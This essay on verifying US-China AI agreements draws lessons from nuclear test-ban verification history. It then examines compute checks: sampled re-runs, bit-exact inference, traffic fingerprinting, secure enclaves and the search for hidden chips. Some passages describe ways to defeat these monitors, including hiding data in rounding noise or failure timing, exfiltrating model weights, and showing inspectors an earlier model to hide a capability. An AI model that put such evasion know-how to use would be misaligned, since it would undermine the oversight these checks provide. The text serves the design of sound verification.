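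Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as satellite technology advanced. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies could tell scientific satellites from military ones fairly easily, and few other activities depended on satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, saying it wasn't a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could expose too much about American space systems.

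Nuclear technology is also hard to divide into civilian and military, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But it has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and many countries have let inspectors in.

Vaynman and Volpe expect that AI will fall in the dead zone and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems may look the same until someone examines how they work, and armies and businesses are likely to use AI for almost everything.

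Their data support this less strongly than the confident wording suggests. AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and much of military AI seems to fit that description. They are therefore extending a pattern they found in weapons to something rather different.

Verification also depends on what the agreement forbids. An inspector has to tell military AI from civilian AI only if the rule treats them differently. A limit on the size of training runs, or a ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens, could apply to both an army and a chatbot company. The inspector would still have to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity, which can be just as hard. As Gan notes, companies can use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research.

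Katzke and Futerman agree that states are unlikely to control AI in general, but think superintelligence could be an exception, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would depend on it before it existed. They admit that such large data centres might not be necessary if developers learned to train the system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. Size also becomes a weaker sign of a superintelligence project as companies build enormous data centres for ordinary customers. Satellites can show that a building uses a lot of electricity, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

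For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. Xiao similarly proposes a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and an agreed set of critical infrastructure to protect. Governments could tell that a hospital's computers had stopped working without inspecting a model, though investigators might struggle to prove who was responsible. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that with this approach, states can respond only after the damage is done. Governments might be able to tolerate that for a short power cut, but an engineered virus would keep spreading even if both governments knew where it came from.

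## Scientists and verification in nuclear arms control

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, one of Dong's examples of checking without trust, took much longer to negotiate than to invent. Scientists from East and West agreed in 1958 on a network of instruments to police a test ban. Nobody built it, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't ratify a treaty with agreed checks on underground tests until 1990. American and Chinese weapons scientists started working together on related methods in the 1990s, but an espionage scandal ended their cooperation before their governments had any agreement to verify.

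### The Geneva experts

In the 1950s, public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed both superpowers towards a ban on nuclear tests. But in September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products stayed underground, and a ban that covered such tests would need a way to detect them. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a ban a political question, but soon gave in.

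Both governments chose their own delegates, so the meeting wasn't track-two diplomacy. They disagreed about its purpose. The Americans wanted to find out whether a test ban was feasible, and sent physicists and seismologists with three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviets thought the experts were preparing for a treaty that would follow in any case, and included a senior diplomat. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published in a CIA journal, describes one Western team facing four Soviet-bloc delegations.

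The experts had little trouble detecting tests in the air or the sea. To detect underground tests, they had to rely on seismic waves, and Rainier was the only underground nuclear test that had given them any data. The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was "first motion". An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them.

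The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was meant to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. That would have left 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to investigate. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member able to veto an inspection. The experts left the question open.

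The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate "on the basis of the experts' report", according to the text published by the American Presidency Project. Within five months his government had lost faith in the report. The United States had held more underground tests in Nevada that October, and two of them produced usable seismic data. American officials concluded that the network would reach its 90 percent target only for explosions of about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

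Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then worked out that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might shrink its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade one. A second group of experts met in late 1959 and couldn't agree on a joint statement. Each side proposed a way of handling the readings from the Nevada tests that favoured its own government's position. The Americans wanted to average all the readings, while the Soviets wanted to leave out stations at distances where the Earth's structure weakens the waves.

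### Three inspections or eight

The governments then argued about how many inspections to allow. In 1960 the Americans proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events, which they expected to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. They thought this would be enough to deter cheating. The Soviets feared espionage and later offered three. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten visits, and Khrushchev would accept two or three.

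However, better earthquake records had by then reduced the expected number of larger unidentified events in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. Three visits would have covered 20 to 30 percent of them, close to the share the Americans had thought sufficient in 1960. This comparison slightly favors Khrushchev's position, since Kennedy also wanted to ban smaller tests, but it suggests that the remaining gap had more to do with politics than with seismology. Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and he had reason to doubt that it would approve an inspection quota that Moscow could accept. A moratorium without inspections had also ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that it had obviously been preparing for some time.

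The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground. It had no verification provisions, because each state expected to detect the forbidden tests with its own instruments. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Gardels credits the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from East and West that began in 1957, with influencing this treaty. Three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting did suggest sealed automatic seismic stations, and the Soviet government took up the idea and proposed three sites. But the stations were meant to police underground tests, which the treaty didn't cover. The scientists' idea reached their governments, but they didn't get the agreement they had designed.

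Later data showed that the pessimists of 1959 were badly wrong. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that would be hard to tell from explosions, but the true number was about zero. The Geneva experts were right that states could police a ban, but mostly wrong about how to do it. First motion, the method they had agreed on, was very unreliable. Seismologists found a better one in the early 1960s, when they noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar strength. By the late 1960s they could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

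### Seismometers at the test sites

In 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Stations anywhere in the world could detect an explosion of that size, so the dispute was now about measuring it. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the seismic waves, but the formula depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give later versions for the two main test sites:

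- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviets of cheating. American experts had known since the 1960s that they needed to correct for this, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

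Measurements of known explosions could have settled the matter. But the treaty provided for the two countries to exchange yields and other data only after ratification, which senators held up partly because they doubted the measurements. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the exchange finally took place in June 1988. The US government had called Soviet violations "likely", but van der Vink and Paine find that all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, allowing for random scatter in the estimates.

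In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group that opposed nuclear testing, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that researchers from three American universities set up the first station near Semipalatinsk that July.

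The Soviet government had approved the project, but the American government hadn't sponsored it. In October the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US officials wouldn't let the Soviet scientists visit the American station sites, because they didn't represent their government. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests, so the Americans were monitoring an inactive test site. An earlier Los Angeles Times (1986) report said the Soviet Union hadn't decided whether the Americans could record its tests if it resumed them. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive their stations were.

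The governments organised the next experiment themselves. Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX, which calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable near the bomb. The cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Soviet Union preferred seismometers many miles away. The two governments agreed to allow both methods and to explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at each country's test site. The United States held its test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union held its test at Semipalatinsk in September. Each country's scientists measured the explosion at the other's site.

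The experiment let the two sides compare their methods on the same explosions before they wrote the verification protocol. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits this comparison with making agreement on it possible. American intelligence agencies also had to assess whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance, and they gave the Senate Intelligence Committee their final estimate in July 1990. The Senate approved the treaty and its new protocol unanimously that September, and it took effect in December.

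The private project's contribution is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved it shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verifying a test ban. By letting Americans put instruments so close to its main test site, the Soviet government also gave better evidence of its intentions than another declaration would have. But the protocol depended on the weapons laboratories and on a method the NRDC hadn't used. The private scientists probably made the official experiment easier to imagine, though the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, probably did more.

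The agreement also restricted the two militaries fairly little. The director of the US arms control agency had wanted a limit of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon had proposed 100, but his defense secretary insisted on 150. When President George H. W. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, his administration said it would consider further limits only after an implementation period of no fixed length. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the doubts about verification were mainly a pretext for people who wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but the administration's reluctance after the measurement problem had been solved supports their conclusion.

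### The American and Chinese laboratories

Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear scientists began with visits in the late 1970s. The best-informed witness, though hardly an impartial one, is Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the later programme. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes how one of his predecessors visited China's test site at Lop Nur in 1982, walked through the tunnels and collected rock samples. Five Americans visited the site in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them had ties to intelligence analysis. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what visitors learned about the tunnels and geology later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons.

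*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how a State Department official asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to set up formal exchanges. Officials from six American agencies supervised the exchanges and limited them to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. The director of China's weapons academy could approve scientific visits himself, but needed permission from his superiors if foreign officials were involved.

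The scientists agreed to develop technology for arms control and nonproliferation, and to learn how each other's facilities worked. They held five large workshops in two years. In June 1998 they spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting methods into one system for guarding nuclear material. The demonstration was useful, but it measured nothing about either country's weapons, and neither government had promised the other to keep to any limit that the system could be used to check.

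Friendly visits could not replace such a check. When Hecker toured the weapons academy in October 1994, he found his hosts candid and learned a lot about them. That same week, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. The test didn't break any agreement, but Hecker didn't know about it at the time.

In the same month as the Beijing demonstration, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether two satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee later examined the weapons laboratories. In May 1999 it reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats had adopted the report unanimously.

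The espionage seems to have been real. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah also found that China had obtained classified information by spying. But the panel thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it saw potential value in the laboratory contacts. The evidence that the exchanges were to blame is weak. An informant gave the CIA the key documents in 1995, and the joint projects didn't begin until 1997. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory says the exchanges had elaborate controls from the start, though he was defending his own field.

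The programme ended anyway. China broke off contact with the American laboratories for several years, and Congress and American agencies also discouraged contact. In 2004 the Chinese weapons academy was willing to resume if a senior American official would write that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Hecker says that officials in George W. Bush's administration could agree to "legal", but not to "beneficial". The Chinese scientists cared about the wording because many people in China had believed the Cox Report and thought less of them. The civilian laboratories resumed cooperation and helped protect radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The weapons laboratories never resumed their programme, although the Chinese academy continued to cooperate with Russia's weapons laboratories.

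### From explosions to models

The Geneva experts' mistakes are a reason to be careful with early verdicts on AI. They had data from one underground explosion, and their successors had only slightly more when they declared the network inadequate. People who test AI for dangerous capabilities also use young methods and may be wrong about which will last. Vaynman and Volpe's "insurmountable challenges" could become less serious with better methods, as the problem of Romney's earthquakes did. But seismology improved with the help of US government funding, which rose from about $0.7 million a year for pure seismology before 1960 to roughly the $18 million that a panel of experts had recommended.

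Seismologists also had the advantage that the Earth stays much the same, so once they had calibrated their instruments for Semipalatinsk, they could use the result for decades. An evaluator who has learned to test one AI model may have to start again with the next.

The Joint Verification Experiment is a good precedent for AI testing. American and Chinese evaluators could run both countries' tests on the same model and find out why their results differ before anyone writes a rule. That could narrow disputes like the one between CAISI and DeepSeek over V4. If the model had open weights, neither team would have to visit the other country. But the evaluators would need their governments' approval for the results to count. They would also need protection from the next espionage scandal, which is a serious problem because Americans already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models.

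The biggest difference between a bomb and an AI model is that an explosion has a physical signature. It sends seismic waves across borders, even if the country responsible wants to keep it secret. A model's capability has no such signature. Training uses chips and electricity, but a model that can help design a virus and one that can't are both large files of numbers. To tell them apart, someone has to test them on a task, and the result depends on the task, the tools the model has and whether it performs as well as it can. Seismic formulas convert an explosion's magnitude into kilotons, although they could be wrong by a factor of three when applied to the wrong type of rock. No similar formula converts a model's test score into an amount of danger.

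An AI capability is also easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Muffling a nuclear explosion requires a huge cavity, and the United States had trouble making one even for an explosion of only 100 tons. It planned the cavity in 1962 at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that and hadn't started building it. An AI developer who wants to hide a capability may only need to give inspectors an earlier version of the model, or train the current one to refuse certain questions.

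A test ban also restrains weapons development because designers need explosions to find out whether a new bomb works. But AI developers can test a dangerous capability on a computer without anyone outside the building noticing. They can also train the model further or give it better tools after an inspection, whereas the yield of a past explosion never changes.

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty dealt with a similar difficulty by banning only the tests they could observe from outside. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably a rule about chips and large data centres. Developers might respond to such a rule by training their models in smaller data centres, much as the superpowers moved their tests underground in response to the 1963 treaty.

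## Checking what another state's AI chips are used for

To enforce a rule about AI chips, inspectors would have to check whether the chips a state has reported (its declared compute) are used only as their owners claim. They would also have to check whether the state has a large stock of chips it hasn't reported (its undeclared compute).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, makes the point that a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 10 percent of those in hidden ones, a careful cheat has only about a 10 percent chance of being caught. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

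### A check on declared chips

Suppose the two countries have agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A Chinese company has declared a data centre near Hangzhou with 100,000 chips, and says they spent the past three months answering customers' questions with an existing model. American inspectors could check this as follows:

1. The company keeps a record of every workload, including the model, the inputs and the outputs.
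2. It computes a hash of each record and gives the inspectors the hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The company has now committed itself to its records without showing them to anyone.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The company delivers the matching records to a secured computer, which runs those workloads again and compares the results.
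5. The inspectors learn only whether the results matched.

If the company had really used the chips to train a new model, it would have had to invent its answers to customers, and these wouldn't match the re-run.

The inspectors don't need to check every record. If a share ε of the records is false and they check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − ε)^*n*

If one record in 1,000 is false, each check has a 0.999 chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss it is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of catching the company, whether it has a million records or a trillion.

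A thousandth of the data centre's capacity is 100 chips, far too few for a large training run. Sampling is therefore good at catching a big diversion of computing power, as long as the company can't log a month of training as a single record. The inspectors could prevent that by sampling hours of chip time instead of records. But it is very bad at catching rare misuse. If ten conversations in a billion break a rule, 3,000 checks have about a 0.003 percent chance of including one of them.

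The company could also record its legitimate work correctly but leave out the training run. To catch this, inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. If the work needed only 60,000 of the 100,000 chips, the company would have to explain what the other 40,000 were doing. Power meters would help, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones.

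It is harder to tell from power use what kind of work the chips are doing, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training on a power meter (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators who disguise their training as something else.

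### Getting the re-run to match

The sampling formula assumes that a re-run settles whether a record is true. But a model can give slightly different results when running the same question twice, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

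AI chips do enormous numbers of such additions, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. If inspectors dismiss the resulting differences as noise, an operator can use them to hide messages, or software changes that free up capacity for undeclared work.

Most of the noise turns out not to be random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on rented Nvidia chips with standard software, and found that repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results down to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was one of them. For everything else, an inspector could reproduce the results exactly if the operator recorded:

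- the type of chip
- the exact weights of the model
- how the operator divided the model among its chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the number of requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last item changes often, and it adds one number per step to the record.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's AI chips on an ordinary processor. A language model consists mostly of two kinds of repeated block. In tests on a small Qwen model from Alibaba, the program exactly matched four types of Nvidia chip on the simpler kind. On the more complicated kind, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens, or word fragments.

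The inspectors therefore don't need to own the same chips as the company they are checking. Imitating a chip is slow, but they only have to do it for the sample. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough. Re-running 3,200 typical exchanges with a fairly large model would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter.

The main limitation is that these results cover only inference, which means running a finished model. The agreement in the example limits training, which uses more of the operations whose order varies. DeepSeek already replaces these operations with versions that always add in the same order, so the problem may be solvable. The program also imitates only Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects the method to work for other manufacturers, and researchers have already studied how AMD's chips round, but the tests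 included no Huawei chips.

Exact matching could expose smuggled Nvidia chips, as reading serial numbers could. Rounding errors depend on the chip, so a company that listed its Nvidia chips as Huawei ones would fail the check even if it had kept to the agreement.

Operators could in theory avoid re-runs by proving mathematically that each answer came from the declared model. But a full proof takes around 15 minutes for a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this to milliseconds by checking only part of the calculation. The operator commits to every intermediate value, and the inspector follows a random path from the answer back to the question, checking the arithmetic at each step. In the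 paper's experiments, this always caught a model that behaved very differently from the declared one. The method offers weaker guarantees against subtler cheating, and it reveals some of the values inside the model, which the operator may want to keep secret.

### Recording the traffic

Inspectors can't re-run a workload that the operator never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A device on the outgoing cables would hash the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick any hash and ask the operator to produce the data behind it and show which declared workload it came from. The operator could still train a secret model inside the building, but would struggle to get it out.

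The inspectors may worry that the operator will sneak data past such a device, and the operator may worry that the device will send the inspectors more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries without needing a processor that both sides trust. They use passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre so that each side gets its own copy of the signal. The operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive, and the inspectors can check that the operator's equipment hasn't altered it.

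Data packets contain some random numbers, and whoever chooses them could use them to hide a message. To prevent this, each side commits to a number in advance, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a message by varying their timing.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If inspectors have to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy and the operator in control of all the answers. Exact re-running could prevent most of this leakage, so the traffic recorder works much better if exact re-running works too.

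An operator could also fake hardware failures and send a message through their timing. This method would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so sending a page of 3,000 characters would take more than three weeks. The design is therefore much better at containing a large model than at containing a short answer.

The design still needs testing in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also works only if data can't leave except through the monitored cables. Radio signals, power lines and heat can all carry data, and the operator owns the building, so someone would have to watch it too.

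### Hardware that both sides can trust

Whatever the method, the inspectors need a computer that both sides trust for the re-run. The Americans need to know that it runs the workload faithfully, and the Chinese company needs to know that it won't copy the model. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

Checking how AI chips are used is especially hard for the United States and China. American companies use chips designed in the United States. Chinese companies use Nvidia chips where they can get them, and increasingly use Chinese ones, partly because of US export controls. Each side would suspect the other's chips of having a hidden function that falsifies results or leaks secrets.

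Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced secure enclaves, hardware-protected parts of a processor that keep data secret from the machine's owner and can prove what code ran. American inspectors would be relying on proof from a Chinese product if a data centre used Huawei chips, while with Nvidia chips the Chinese operator would be accepting a rival's product as an official source of information about its activities.

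Such security features also have a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student broke an Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and that 55 flaws came to light in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

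Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design. But the manufacturer would have to disclose the design, and some kinds of tampering are extremely hard to see. A study of chip manufacturing cited by Cankaya and colleagues concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more promising approach that doesn't require one machine both sides trust completely. In a small, shared facility, the inspectors supply and run the computers while the company guards the exits. The inspectors can believe the result because they chose the chips. The company can search everyone who leaves and limit what goes out over the cables, so even a computer rigged to steal the model couldn't send it anywhere.

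The inspectors' computers still have to run the company's workloads. If the company converts its code to run on Nvidia chips instead of Huawei chips, the rounding will change and the results will match only approximately. Cankaya's program avoids this problem, but only for workloads that originally ran on Nvidia chips. Chinese inspectors could, in principle, use it on Chinese processors to check an American company's Nvidia workloads exactly. American inspectors would need a similar program for Huawei's chips. Copying the company's setup with Chinese hardware would bring back the original problem. If the company used advanced Nvidia chips, the inspectors would need an American export licence to bring their own to Hangzhou.

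A much simpler option is to restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

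Limiting connection speeds may not work for long, because developers are learning to train models with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models are small, but Ansari found no published analysis of how slow a connection would have to be to prevent developers from training a frontier model.

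### Six layers of checking

Since any single method might fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using several. It describes six layers, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared chips.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of what they have run | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
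| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the work | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to inspectors confidentially | Could start soon, but how well they would work is unclear |
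| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but how well they would work is unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already exists, but its results are hard for others to check |

The first three layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the features that AI chips would need, and another four years before enough chips have them. If companies started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and the end of 2034. Devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind in less than two years, but they expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

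Funding has been small for a problem of this size. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of such devices, and in 2025 announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods, not all of it for verification. Even at the upper figure, the total is less than the roughly $18 million that US government support for seismology reached in the early 1960s, when a dollar bought far more.

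The layers that depend on people are the closest to usable. A large project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a state could give the forbidden work to a small, carefully chosen group, and AI systems that write code will make such groups more productive.

Whistleblower programmes also need the cooperation of the state whose violations they are meant to expose. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco who tells a foreign inspector about a secret project would normally risk prosecution. Both governments would have to give legal protection to people who make such reports, let inspectors meet staff regularly and perhaps allow rewards. A government that agreed to this would give some evidence of its intentions, but employees might not trust the protection until someone had tested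 it.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Checks on declared chips don't help if the forbidden training run uses undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of finding hidden chips and examines how small a data centre must be to escape each method.

Sales and company records are a good place to start because so few companies make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the others. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

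Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. Chips could help show where they are by answering timed messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network for this would cost less than $1 million over several years. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

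Supply records also become less useful to the Americans as China makes more of its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from the factory onwards, and stopping production at any factory where this is impossible. China would then have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors or close them, while American export controls have made those factories a national priority. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest part for these two countries.

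States can use satellites to look for data centres directly. A site with about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s.

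That figure is based on little evidence, mainly the results of one program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a state put the chips underground or inside a factory, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

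Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to examine each one. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Inspectors would also need the records from the other country's power companies.

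Whether a hidden stock of 10,000 H100 chips matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a plausible rate, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18. They would reach the lowest limit in about three days, but would need about eight years to reach the highest. A strict limit would therefore be very hard to verify, while a loose one might be fairly easy.

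The loose limit would become less useful as training needed less computing power. A state could also split a training run between small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, and they could start as soon as both governments let them in. These inspections wouldn't find chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began, so an accurate first count is very important.

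### What the checks can't show

Even if all of this works and inspectors confirm that no one in either country has trained a model above the limit, someone still has to show that keeping to the limit makes anyone safer, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges. A company can stay below a training limit and still improve a model by training it further on specialised data, by distillation, or by giving it more computing power when it answers. Ansari lists all three as loopholes in existing limits.

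Dangerous use may also involve too few chips to notice. An agreement about thousands of chips doesn't cover someone who runs a powerful model on a few. If the model has open weights, as most Chinese ones do, that person could be in any country. Even if the company in Hangzhou accounted for every hour of its chips' time, inspectors would learn nothing about what other people do with copies of its model.

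Re-running an agreed safety test can also confirm that a company tested the right model and reported its score correctly. But if the test covers only forbidden content, even a perfect re-run won't measure uplift.

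## Checking another state's claim that a model is safe

Chinese officials pass on a safety claim from the company in Hangzhou: "Our model scored below the danger threshold on a biological-weapons test." The claim could be true even if the model would help someone make a weapon. The company might have tested an old version, asked easy questions, or relied on refusals that a user can remove. American officials could depend on the claim only if everything in the first column of this table were true.

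| What has to be true | Evidence needed | Tool that could supply it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Proof that users' answers come from the tested file | Secure enclaves that sign the model's hash | Proposals for closed models, simple for open weights |
| The test ran as described | The questions, settings, code and answers | Secure enclaves, or a re-run by outsiders | A first pilot with a commercial model |
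| The test measures the danger | Studies that link scores to what people can do with the model's help | Uplift studies | No agreed test or threshold |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Results from skilled testers with time, tools and a version without safeguards | Independent testing with deep access | Possible if the developer cooperates, but never conclusive |
| The safeguards hold after release | Repeated attempts to break them, and records of misuse | Attack tests and continuous monitoring | Partly possible for closed models, but not for open weights |

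### Which model the company tested

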